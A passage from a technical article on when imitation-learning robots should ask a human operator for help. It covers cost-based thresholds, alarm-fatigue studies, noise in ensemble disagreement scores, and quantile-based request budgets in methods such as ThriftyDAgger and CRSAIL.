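The formula still assumes that a takeover never spoils an episode that the robot would have completed. In Lee and colleagues' simulated tasks, the software that played the expert succeeded in 100% of its interventions in stacking, 98% in plugging and 93% in pushing an object into position. Suppose the expert fails 7% of the time regardless of what the robot would have done. Each request then takes an average of 4.8 minutes (two minutes plus 7% of 40), and the robot should ask only if its own chance of failing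 exceeds 12%. That reduces requests from 254 to about 106. Even a slightly unreliable expert therefore makes a large difference when the robot itself succeeds 95% of the time.

### How people respond to frequent false alarms

The analysis so far assumes that the operator answers every request. Experiments suggest that people stop responding to alarms when most of them are false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had students run a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system flagged containers as faulty while the students also did mental arithmetic. In every condition, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of the good ones. Only the base rate of faults differed, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

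In the first experiment, 56 participants had no way of checking an alarm. By the second block of 100 containers, participants responded to about 16% of the alarms when 10% were true, but to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Of the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

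Ignoring the alarms was often the sensible choice. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so responding raised their expected score only if more than half of the alarms were true. In effect, they were applying the cost rule to their own gains and losses. An operator would have a similar reason to ignore requests that her employer wants her to answer if every interruption hurt her other work but a robot's failure did not affect her.

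Other people adjust their responses more gradually. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task along with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of them responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. People can also respond more slowly when fewer alarms are true. Manzey and colleagues report that Getty and colleagues found mostly quick responses when at least 39% of warnings were true, but a clear shift to slow ones at 25%.

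This behaviour would bend the tradeoff curve downward. If operators answered requests at exactly the rate at which the robot needed help, but couldn't tell needed requests from wasted ones, they would answer 27% of 100 requests and prevent about seven failures. At 438 requests, they would answer 10% and prevent fewer than five, even though the robot had asked for help in 45 episodes that would fail without it. Lowering the threshold would then increase both interruptions and failures.

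Robot operators are probably better placed than those assumptions imply, because they can usually look through a camera before deciding. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could check each alarm against perfectly accurate data, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, nobody ignored more than 90% of them, and participants made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Checking left them less time for the arithmetic task, where they completed about 61 orders when half or fewer of the alarms were true, compared with 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment with 60 people lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and most participants kept checking. A fourth experiment added another task, and the extra workload affected how people responded.

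Results from driving studies are less consistent. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received at least one false alarm moved over more slowly than those who had received only true ones, but a second false alarm made no further difference. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored warnings at both high and low reliability, and the paper cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied equally often despite different false alarm rates. A designer therefore has to measure how often and how quickly her own operators respond instead of relying on published response rates.

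When designers set hospital alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, staff can become less responsive to the alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient-monitor alarms were false, and intensive-care nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately switched them off. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, the 15 participants whose alarm settings were adapted to the patient received fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them than the 15 with default settings. Lower workload, greater trust, or both may explain the higher response rate.

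### When wasted requests are worth tolerating

If a missed failure could injure someone, the cost rule supports a very low threshold. Luo and colleagues give false alarms lower priority because an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience, while a missing one can lead to catastrophe. Lee and colleagues rank the two errors the same way for training. In their view, an unnecessary request just produces an ordinary demonstration, whereas a missed failure can take the robot far from the states it needs to learn about.

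In the 1,000-episode example, raising the time lost to a missed failure from 40 minutes to 2,000 lowers the threshold to −1.89. The robot would then ask for help in about 972 episodes, so a person might as well supervise all of them. With the better score, whose failure mean is 2.5, it would ask in about 649. A better score is therefore more valuable when missed failures waste more time.

One experiment suggests that people can tolerate a fair number of false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots steer a cursor while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. For one group of 12 pilots, an automated alert made as many false alarms as misses. For a second group of 12, it made four false alarms per miss. The second group distinguished conflicts from harmless traffic much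 better, and its average tracking error was about 11% lower. Wickens and Colcombe think these pilots tracked better because they had less need to watch the traffic display when the alert was silent. Responses were about a second slower in some conditions.

The two groups consisted of different people, and the large improvement in detection remains partly unexplained. More importantly, about 70% of the alerts were true even in the group with more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to rare events, where the share of true alerts can be far below half. In the 1,000-episode example, that share is 27% at 100 requests and lower for every larger budget.

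Another way to tolerate more wasted requests is to shorten the time each one takes. Suppose a camera view lets the operator recognize and dismiss a wasted request in 15 seconds, while a needed one still takes two minutes and a missed failure still loses 40. The best threshold falls to about −0.64. The robot makes 750 requests and misses about one failure, and the total time lost drops from 961 minutes to about 306. This assumes that the operator never dismisses a needed request by mistake and loses nothing else to the interruptions. With 701 wasted requests among the 750, both assumptions would need testing at the operator's actual workload.

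## Checking whether noise inflates the disagreement score

In the 1,000-episode example, the scores of successful episodes follow a single bell curve. A real robot's scores may have a second peak, because the members of an ensemble also disagree where demonstrations are plentiful but inconsistent. Help requests in those places take up the operator's time but prevent few failures, so a designer should look for such places before choosing a threshold.

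### How noise gets into the score

Take a single action component, such as a gripper's sideways displacement in centimetres. Near some state $s$, the training data contain $n$ demonstrated actions that scatter around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$. A network that minimizes squared error predicts roughly the local average. Each member trains on its own bootstrapped sample and so arrives at a slightly different average, and the variance among the members is about

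$$u(s)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

A high score can therefore mean that the robot has few examples or that its examples are noisy.

| | Familiar but noisy | Rare but quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the demonstrated actions | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Demonstrations nearby | 30 | 2 |
| Disagreement score | 0.0030 | 0.00125 |

With a threshold of 0.002, the robot would ask for help in the noisy state, which it has seen often, and act alone in the quiet state, which it has seen only twice. Demonstrators would have to supply 72 examples of the noisy state to bring its score down to the quiet state's.

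For most tasks, the robot has more reason to ask for help in the quiet state, even though the members disagree less there. In the noisy state, the members' averages differ by about 0.055 cm, which hardly matters if the demonstrators succeeded with actions that varied by 0.30 cm. In the quiet state the members differ by only 0.035 cm, but that is 70% of the variation among the demonstrators, who may have needed to be precise.

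The formula is least accurate for very small samples. The scatter between two examples is usually smaller than the true scatter, so resampling them produces a variance nearer 0.0006 than 0.00125. But about 14% of bootstrapped samples contain neither example, and a member trained on one of those samples has to extrapolate from other states, which adds disagreement.

Training ensemble members without resampling the data doesn't reliably prevent noise from inflating the disagreement score. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the common alternative to resampling, in which every member trains on the same data and only the random seed differs. If such members all computed the local average exactly, they would agree however noisy the examples were, but real networks fit the noise in slightly different ways. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*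 (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the spread among members followed noise more closely than it followed the density of the data.

The formula also has no term for completely new states, where $n$ is zero and all of the disagreement comes from extrapolation. Scores there are often much higher than any that noise produces, but they don't always rise in proportion to the danger. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested ensembles that predict how a scene will develop. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 near the training data but 0.03 further away, where disagreement was almost useless for identifying the worst predictions. These ensembles predict the surroundings instead of actions, so the result only suggests that robot policies might have the same problem.

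### Several valid actions

Demonstrators can also differ because the task has more than one solution. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and 15 demonstrations pass it 1 cm to the left and 15 pass it 1 cm to the right. What the members learn from these examples depends on the type of network.

Some networks can represent several options and choose one of them. If three of five members go left around an obstacle and two go right, the variance is 0.96, hundreds of times the score of the familiar noisy state. The request for help is unnecessary if the robot would otherwise have followed one member around the obstacle, but it is needed if the robot averages their proposals, because it would then move 0.2 cm to the left and hit the obstacle.

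Networks that minimize squared error average the two options, so each member's action is to go almost straight ahead, which causes a collision. The variance among the members is only about 1/30, or 0.033. More data would lower it further, to 0.0033 with 300 demonstrations.

A policy may also settle on one option and ignore the other. *REALM* (2025) describes a system that tries to match the type of human assistance to the type of variability in the demonstrations. In its simulated navigation test, many of the mistakes occurred because the policy did not reproduce the full range of demonstrated behaviour. If every member settles on the same option, the robot passes the obstacle safely, but the disagreement score does not show that there was a choice.

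Lee and colleagues tested how having two solutions to a task affects ensembles of diffusion policies, which can represent several options. In their simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. One software expert tended to rotate the block clockwise and another anticlockwise. Lee and colleagues trained policies either on both experts or on the anticlockwise one alone, then compared the requests for help with the outcomes of episodes run without help.

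| Score | One expert: miss rate | One expert: false alarm rate | Two experts: miss rate | Two experts: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance among five policies | 0% | 89% | 71% | 10% |
| ThriftyDAgger (variance and risk) | 0% | 98% | 42% | 34% |
| Diff-DAgger (reconstruction error) | 17% | 8% | 0% | 48% |

Having two experts caused the variance score to miss more failures, though one might have expected more wasted requests. Lee and colleagues suggest that the experts' diverging plans raised the variance in the training data. Their thresholds are quantiles of the scores on the same data, so high variance there produces a high threshold, which the score may not exceed even when the policy is heading for failure. They suspect that this also explains some poor training results. With two experts and camera images, policies trained through the ensemble's requests succeeded in 59%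 of episodes, compared with 71% for policies that copied the same number of demonstrations.

The one-expert and two-expert tests differed in more than the number of experts. The threshold was the 0.99 quantile for one expert and the 0.9 quantile for two, but with two experts the score had to exceed it twice in a row. The reported accuracies also imply that between 50% and 79% of the two-expert episodes failed, depending on the method, so the mix of successes and failures differed between methods. Even so, the drop from catching all failures to catching 29% of them is too large to dismiss.

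The pushing policies predicted 32 actions at a time. Lee and colleagues note that small differences between two plans can grow along the sequence until they dominate the variance. Comparing only the first few actions avoids this growth but makes the estimate less accurate.

### What noise does to a request budget

Suppose 15% of the successful episodes in the 1,000-episode example pass a noisy station, such as a bin where parts lie at random angles and almost any grasp works. Passing it adds 2 to an episode's score but doesn't make failure any more likely. To stay within a budget of 100 requests, the threshold must now rise from 1.42 to about 2.04. The robot then catches 15 failures instead of 27, and about 69 of its 100 requests come from episodes that pass the station.

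If the designer kept the old threshold of 1.42, the robot would still catch 27 failures but would need about 192 requests. Noise therefore causes missed failures when the threshold adapts to the budget, and extra work for the operator when the threshold is fixed.

A log of help requests can suggest that noise is inflating the disagreement score. If one stage of a task accounts for 69% of the requests but operators rarely see anything wrong there, the designer should examine the demonstrations from that stage. If many of them start from nearly the same state but differ widely in their actions, the disagreement probably comes from noise or from demonstrators choosing between several solutions. If there are few demonstrations near the states where the requests occur, it probably comes from a lack of data.

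### Separating predicted noise from disagreement

Each member of an ensemble can learn to predict the noise as well as the action. Member $k$ then outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, and the total variance splits into two terms, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2}_{\text{predicted noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{spread of the members}}$$

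Textbooks call these terms aleatoric and epistemic. The disagreement score is already the epistemic term, so the split does not change it. The familiar noisy state still scores higher than the rare quiet one. But the split does give the designer an estimate of the noise, $\sigma^2$. The spread is about $\sigma^2/n$, so dividing it by this estimate leaves about $1/n$, which depends only on the number of examples, $n$.

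| | Familiar but noisy | Rare but quiet | Two routes, blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted noise | 0.090 | 0.0025 | 1.0 |
| Spread of the members | 0.0030 | 0.00125 | 0.033 |
| Spread divided by noise | 0.033 | 0.50 | 0.033 |

Dividing the disagreement by the predicted noise ranks the noisy and quiet states correctly. It doesn't help at the obstacle, where the robot is about to collide but the ratio is the same as in the harmless noisy state. The large predicted noise is the only sign of trouble there. A designer should therefore look at both the disagreement and the predicted noise, and plot the demonstrated actions wherever the predicted noise is high, since two separate clusters suggest two solutions.

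The method depends on an accurate estimate of the noise, which networks often fail to provide. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under the usual training loss, the best variance estimate is the average squared gap between the data and the prediction. On average, this equals the true noise plus the squared error of the prediction, so the estimate includes the network's own error. If the members' average in the rare quiet state is wrong by 0.30 cm, the predicted noise could rise from 0.0025 to 0.0925. The ratio would then fall from 0.50 to 0.014, below that of the noisy state, and the robot would not ask for help despite its large error. Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that reduces the overestimate but does not remove it. A network that memorizes its few examples has the opposite problem, since it predicts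 almost no noise and the robot asks too often.

### Comparing distributions instead of single actions

When a policy chooses among discrete actions, each member gives every action a probability. The counterpart of the spread is then mutual information, which Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, write as

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

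Here $p_k$ is member $k$'s set of probabilities, $\bar p$ is their average, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Suppose all five members give left and right a probability of one half each. Both terms are 0.69, so the mutual information is zero, and the robot can pick either side without asking. If three members instead give left a probability of one and the other two give right a probability of one, the first term is 0.67 and the second is zero, so the mutual information is 0.67. The entropy of the average is nearly the same in both cases, so a threshold on it could not distinguish members that all rate the two options as equally good from members that disagree.

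*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to continuous actions. Its policies use flow matching, in which a network starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps toward an action. The score measures how differently a second policy would have moved the numbers at each point along the first policy's path. If both policies have learned to pass an obstacle on either side, they will move the same starting numbers similarly, so the score stays low even though different starting numbers lead to different sides.

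Keller and colleagues compared the flow-matching score with simpler ones on ten simulated household tasks, using a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction. The rank correlation between a task's average score and the policy's failures was 0.75 for the flow-matching score and 0.56 for a plain distance between two policies' actions. The entropy of the language model's output had almost no correlation with failures, at −0.09. Römer and colleagues had found 0.71, 0.50 and 0.10 for the same three scores. The scores ranked in the same order in both studies, though each study used only three training runs.

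Thresholds on single numbers also ignore how uncertainty changes over time. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) gave a small network the whole sequence of uncertainty estimates for each action, with separate estimates of noise and lack of knowledge. After training on steps that a person had labelled as needing help or not, the network triggered help requests at about 47% of steps in failing episodes and 5% in successful ones, compared with 12% and 3% for a threshold on entropy. Much of this improvement may come from the step labels, which the threshold did not use, because the network triggered requests at only 11% and 1% of steps when trained with labels for whole episodes.

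### How well the split works under artificial noise

Toure and Stephens measured how much noise inflates mutual information. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the labels in two sets of training images with random ones, which adds noise without changing the images. They then divided the percentage change in mutual information by the percentage change in the estimated noise. This ratio would be zero if the two estimates were perfectly separated, and one if they rose by the same percentage.

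When Toure and Stephens trained the whole network, the ratio was at most 0.04. When they trained only the final part on top of a frozen network from an earlier task, it ranged from 0.74 to 1.83. At the lowest level of label noise, the measure meant to capture missing knowledge thus changed proportionally more than the measure of noise. They attribute this to the frozen network, whose features were not optimized for estimating uncertainty.

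These experiments used image classifiers that sample their weights from a learned distribution, so the figures don't transfer directly to an ensemble of robot policies. But Toure and Stephens report that de Jong and colleagues found pretrained ensembles worse than ensembles trained from scratch at separating noise from missing knowledge. Many robot policies build on a pretrained vision network, so this result matters in practice.

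A designer can run a similar test on her own ensemble. She picks a familiar region with consistent demonstrations, adds random noise to the recorded actions there, retrains the members and compares the scores. With 30 demonstrations and a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula predicts a score of about 0.00008. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.30 should raise it to about 0.0031, a factor of 37. If the score in her ensemble rises that much, high scores elsewhere could easily come from noise. If it barely changes, she can look for other explanations.

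### Adding demonstrations to see whether disagreement falls

Retraining on extra demonstrations can't show whether a high score comes from noise or from a lack of data, because $\sigma^2/n$ falls as $n$ grows in either case. Doubling the demonstrations everywhere would halve the score in both the noisy state and the quiet one. Disagreement would persist only where members converge to different solutions, so the test can identify only those states.

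Adding the same small number of demonstrations to each state is more informative. If each state gets two more, the score falls by half in the rare, quiet state (which had two) and by 6% in the familiar, noisy state (which had 30). The size of the drop shows whether another demonstration in that state is worth collecting.

The variance among five ensemble members is noisy. If their proposals are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the variance is about 71% of its average, so retraining alone could double or halve the score of a single state. The designer needs to average over many states in the same region and also retrain once without new data for comparison. With 50 states whose scores vary independently, the uncertainty falls to about 10%, which is small enough to detect a 50% drop in the average score but not a 6% drop. Neighbouring steps of one episode are not independent.

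Keller and colleagues observed something similar when they used uncertainty scores to choose demonstrations for training. Each method made 75 requests and could request a demonstration it already had. On average, about 69 of the requested demonstrations were new with the flow-matching disagreement score, and about 63 were new with another disagreement score. In the remaining cases, disagreement was still highest at a starting point the policy had already trained on. Noise could explain this, but so could too little training on the new examples.

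### Measuring novelty in the state

Noise in the demonstrated actions can't affect a score that compares only states. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses the distance to nearby expert states for this reason. Keller and colleagues compare a policy's internal representation of the current observation with its representations of the training observations. Their score is close to zero at a training observation and close to one far from all the training data, and it requires only one policy.

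They then tested how well each score worked for choosing which episodes to hand over to a stronger policy. On their scale, 0 is random choice and 1 is choice with perfect hindsight. Two versions of the novelty score reached 0.50 and 0.51, compared with 0.48 for the flow-matching disagreement score. Novelty therefore worked about as well as disagreement, and it takes much less compute.

Counting the demonstrations for each task did slightly better than either, at 0.52. The scores mostly reflected which tasks the training data covered. Within a single task, where an operator needs to know which of many similar episodes will go wrong, the results after ten rounds of training were 0.11 and 0.05 for novelty and 0.07 for disagreement. Chance explains part of this weakness, because by then 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting condition, which a score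 computed before the run cannot predict.

Novelty scores can also trigger unnecessary requests for help. Both scores distinguished strongly reworded instructions from the originals almost perfectly, although the correct actions had not changed. Random sensor errors can have a similar effect by making a familiar state look unfamiliar. The scores also miss a blended route around an obstacle, because the state itself is familiar. A designer who replaces disagreement with novelty keeps noise in the actions from affecting the score, but should check for noise in the observations.

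### Separate thresholds and separate responses

If noise is confined to a known region, the designer can leave the score unchanged and give that region its own threshold. In the 1,000-episode example, a robot that never asked for help at the harmless station could use all 100 requests elsewhere and catch about 28 failures. This works only if the station is harmless. If 10 of the 50 failures occurred there, the robot would miss all 10, even with the same 2 points added to their scores.

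| Rule for 100 requests | Failures caught |
|---|---|
| One threshold everywhere | 20 |
| No requests at the station | 23 |
| Threshold of 3.42 at the station and 1.42 elsewhere | 27 |

The separate thresholds catch as many failures as in the original example because they cancel the shift, but estimating them takes more data. Only about 11 of the station's successful episodes would have scores above 3.42, so its threshold would be much less certain than one computed from all 1,000 episodes.

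Sensor noise may call for a different response. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used one signal for unusual observations and another for unexpected results of the robot's actions, each with its own threshold. Unusual observations led the system to clean up the sensor reading, and unexpected results led it to make smaller movements. In simulated manipulation with both kinds of disturbance, the robot succeeded in 80.4% of trials, compared with 59.4% when either signal triggered both responses and 44.6% with no correction.

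The combined rule did worse than no correction at all whenever only the robot's dynamics had changed. Kumar and colleagues cleaned the readings by averaging five fresh ones drawn from the simulator's true state, which no real robot can do exactly. Their second signal was an ensemble's prediction error, not the disagreement among its members. The experiment therefore supports separate responses more than any particular score. On a real robot, averaging a few camera frames before calling a person would be an easy first step, provided that successive frames don't all have the same error.

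### When noise should still trigger a request

Removing every request that comes from noise would be a mistake, because a person can sometimes resolve what more training data cannot. If someone asks a robot to fetch the cup and there are two on the table, more demonstrations won't reveal which one she means, but she can answer in seconds. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) provides evidence from classifiers that predict human-readable concepts before predicting a label. Intervening on the most ambiguous concepts worked consistently better than intervening on those with the most ensemble disagreement. The method learned to recognize ambiguity from human annotators' labels, but robot demonstrations rarely include several people's actions in the same state.

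*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language-model agents that handle customer requests with software tools. The agent lists several readings of the customer's goal and asks the customer only if the readings lead to different actions. If the next action is uncertain under every reading, the agent looks for the missing facts itself. The formula is the same as for mutual information, but it averages over readings of the goal instead of ensemble members, so a high value means ambiguity and not a lack of training. Of the 19,022 steps that Li and colleagues classified, the customer had the missing information in 10.9%, and it was in the software or its rules in 89.1%. A robot could likewise look again from another angle before it asks a person for help.

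A request doesn't help if the person can't predict the outcome either. Keller and colleagues make this point about handing episodes to a stronger policy, where the expected gain is zero if randomness affects both policies equally. With the earlier figures of two minutes for a request and 40 for a missed failure, asking saves time overall only if the person reduces the chance of failure by more than five percentage points. If parts slip at random and the robot fails in 30% of cases and the person in 28%, a request saves 0.8 minutes on average but takes two. If the robot fails in 30% of cases because it can't tell which of two parts the customer ordered, and the person fails in 5%, the same two-minute request saves ten minutes on average.

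A designer can estimate this difference by randomly choosing episodes at the noisy station and letting the operator take over in half of them. With 50 episodes in each half, a difference of 25 percentage points would be easy to detect, but one close to the five-point limit would not.

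## Setting the threshold to reach a target request rate

If a designer knows how many requests her operators can answer, she can set a threshold without failure data. She lets the robot run and records the disagreement score at every step it controls. For a target request rate of $\alpha$, she sets the threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these scores, and the robot asks for help whenever a new score is higher.

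The scores should come from states that the robot reaches by itself, not from the demonstrations. Hsu (2019) described an early version of the rule in *A New Framework for Query Efficient Active Imitation Learning*. A network rates how closely each of the learner's actions resembles the expert's. After every round of training, the threshold moves to a low quantile of those ratings, such as 0.02 or 0.05, and the learner asks the expert when a rating falls below the threshold.

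### A worked example and its margin of error

Suppose the gripper has recorded 20 scores, sorted here from lowest to highest:

0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.004, 0.005, 0.006, 0.007, 0.008, 0.009, 0.011, 0.012, 0.014, 0.016, 0.019, 0.023, 0.028, 0.036, 0.049, 0.088, 0.164

For a request rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th score, 0.049, because two of the 20 scores are above it. The expected rate on new steps is higher, at 14%, because a new score is equally likely to land in any of the 21 positions around the old ones, and three of those positions are above 0.049. Firouzkouhi and colleagues use a correction from conformal prediction, which sets the threshold at the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ of $N$ scores, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. Here that is the 19th score, 0.088, and the expected rate is 9.5%. The correction makes little difference when there are thousands of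 scores.

The achieved rate also depends on which scores are in the sample. With $N$ independent scores, the rate's standard deviation is about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/N}$. For a target of 1%, the corrected rule gives the following ranges.

| Recorded steps | Scores above the threshold | Achieved rate in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
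| 10,000 | about 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

As a rule of thumb, the relative error in the estimated request rate is one divided by the square root of the number of scores above the threshold. A hundred such scores give an error of about 10%. But high scores tend to come in runs, and if the hundred come from four incidents of 25 steps each, the error is closer to 50%. The designer should therefore count incidents instead of individual scores, and keep recording until she has enough.

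Runs of high scores also reduce the number of requests, because one takeover can cover many high scores. To use the whole budget, a designer can merge the recorded alarms as the live system would, then lower the threshold until the merged count matches the budget. If the budget is a share of episodes, the designer can record the highest score in each episode and set the threshold at the quantile of those scores that matches the budget.

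Even with a perfectly placed threshold, the number of requests varies from hour to hour. If requests are independent and average 12 an hour, the hourly number has a standard deviation of about 3.5.

Unlike a raw threshold, a target quantile doesn't have to be chosen again whenever the scale of the scores changes. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) gave EnsembleDAgger a fixed variance threshold of 0.001 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and 0.005 in MiniGrid, a maze of rooms and doors. For ThriftyDAgger, they used the same targets in both, 5% for disagreement and 1% for risk. The expert's share of all steps under ThriftyDAgger still differed, at 21% in MetaDrive and 27% in MiniGrid. These shares far exceed the targets because a takeover lasts many steps.

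### ThriftyDAgger's four thresholds

ThriftyDAgger applies the quantile rule to the ensemble's disagreement and to a separate estimate of risk. The risk is one minus the discounted probability that the policy will reach its goal from the current state, which a network learns to predict. The user chooses only $\alpha$, and the algorithm uses it to compute both thresholds for asking. Two further thresholds determine when the person hands control back.

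| Decision | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask if either value is above | $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of disagreement in states the robot has visited | $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of risk in the same states |
| Hand back if both values are below | Mean squared distance between the person's and the robot's actions in states the person controlled | Median risk in states the robot has visited |

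The algorithm recomputes the thresholds after every episode. The median in the last cell is a strict threshold because half of the states the robot has visited are at least that risky. The person therefore keeps control in many states where the robot would normally act alone. This helps explain why takeovers in the ring-and-peg task averaged 49 actions. Hoque and colleagues note that a different quantile would change the length of takeovers.

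They trained each method for 10,000 steps on the ring-and-peg task, with $\alpha=0.01$ for ThriftyDAgger and its two reduced versions.

| Method | Requests in training | Human actions in training | Unaided successes out of 100 | Successes with help out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 | 20 |
| HG-DAgger (the person decides when to step in) | 124 | 1,705 | 57 | 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 | 11 |
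| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 | 17 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 49 | 18 |
| ThriftyDAgger without disagreement | 60 | 2,555 | 49 | 12 |

A policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 24 unaided trials, even though it had 45 demonstrations and the others started with 30. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger is larger than chance variation across test episodes would usually produce, but this comparison doesn't account for variation between training runs. ThriftyDAgger also collected more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, which probably explains part of its lead. The number of actions can't explain all the differences in success, because the version without disagreement collected 2,555 and did no better than the version without risk, which collected 936.

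SafeDAgger's fixed threshold of 0.008 marked about 20% of states as unsafe, so its results provide little evidence of how well it would use a request budget of 1%.

Hoque and colleagues then tested ThriftyDAgger on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to route a cable in a figure eight around four pegs using only camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 training steps, the ThriftyDAgger policy completed 12 of 15 trials without help, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for a policy trained only on demonstrations. With help available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger each completed all 15 trials and needed six requests. The experiment shows that the quantile rule can work with images on a physical robot, but 15 trials are too few to rank the two methods.

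### Two triggers can double the request rate

ThriftyDAgger asks for help when either disagreement or risk is too high, so its combined request rate can exceed $\alpha$. If the two signals are never high at the same step, the rate is $2\alpha$. In the ring-and-peg task, Hoque and colleagues measured rates of 1.15% for disagreement and 0.79% for risk, which add up to 1.94%. They described each rate as approximately within the budget of 1%.

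Dividing the number of training requests by the number of steps the robot controlled shows how much the second trigger adds.

| Task (target 1%) | Disagreement only | Risk only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and peg | 0.96% | 0.81% | 1.4% |
| Block stacking | 1.2% | 0.46% | 2.6% |
| Cable routing | – | – | 2.3% |

In the ring-and-peg task, each trigger's own request rate was close to the target. The combined rate of 1.4% is lower than the sum of the two rates, perhaps because some states exceeded both thresholds. The rates in the other two tasks were more than twice the target, although the cable-routing figure is based on only 27 requests. Twice the target is an upper limit only for the recorded scores. The policy changes after every episode, and a robot that has just regained control may still be near a state where it needs help, so high scores can be more common in new steps than in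 the recorded ones.

A designer can keep the combined request rate on the recorded steps at or below $\alpha$ by giving each trigger a target rate of $\alpha/2$. The combined rate will fall below $\alpha$ if both triggers fire on some of the same steps. To reach $\alpha$, she can instead convert both signals to percentile ranks, keep the higher rank at each step, and set a single threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of those higher ranks.

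### Choosing states after the episode

A robot that needs a takeover must decide immediately whether to ask. If the expert only supplies training labels, the robot can finish the episode and the designer can choose which states to label afterward. In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) rank visited states by disagreement and send the top share $\alpha$ to the expert. This meets the target rate exactly without a threshold. To save computation, they approximate an ensemble with dropout, running one network several times with different random parts switched off.

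One test of the method used a simulated racing car, with five runs per setting. When the expert labelled 20% of the states, choosing them by disagreement produced a policy that could complete a lap in all five runs, while choosing them at random did so in two. When the expert labelled 40%, random choice also succeeded in all five. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, labelling 10% of the states gave about the same performance as labelling all of them, though no version matched the expert. Disagreement therefore seems most useful when labels are scarce.

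Firouzkouhi and colleagues also label states after each episode, but their method, CRSAIL, uses a fixed threshold and a novelty score instead of disagreement. The score is the distance from a state to the $K$-th nearest state in the expert's data. They use $K=5$ so that a single stray expert state doesn't give the states around it low scores. They run the first policy and compute the threshold from its scores. Each newly labelled state joins the expert's data, which can lower the scores of nearby states, so the learner gradually stops asking about areas it has covered.

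The next table gives the number of labels each method used in three simulated tasks, as a percentage of the number used by DAgger, which labels every state. Each figure is an average over 25 runs.

| Task | CRSAIL | ThriftyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Pushing a cylinder to a target | 28.3% | 64.5% | 54.2% |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | 27.6% | 86.2% |

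CRSAIL needed about a third as many labels as ThriftyDAgger on the pendulum, but more on the hopping task. There the expert usually fell after a few hops, so being near one of its states was a less reliable sign that the learner was doing well. CRSAIL came within 5% of the expert's reward in 74 of its 75 runs, compared with 61 for ThriftyDAgger. All the experts were trained policies, so the experiments measure the number of labels, not the time a person would need to supply them.

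With a fixed threshold, $\alpha$ sets the request rate only for the first policy. Firouzkouhi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.93 or 0.95, so nearly all of the first policy's states were novel enough to label. Over all of training in the pushing task, an $\alpha$ of 0.93 led to labels for 20% to 38% of the states, depending on the size of the initial dataset, and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 led to labels for 6% to 11%. A designer who fixes the threshold at the start therefore can't predict the total workload from $\alpha$ alone.

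### Why regular recalibration keeps the rate constant

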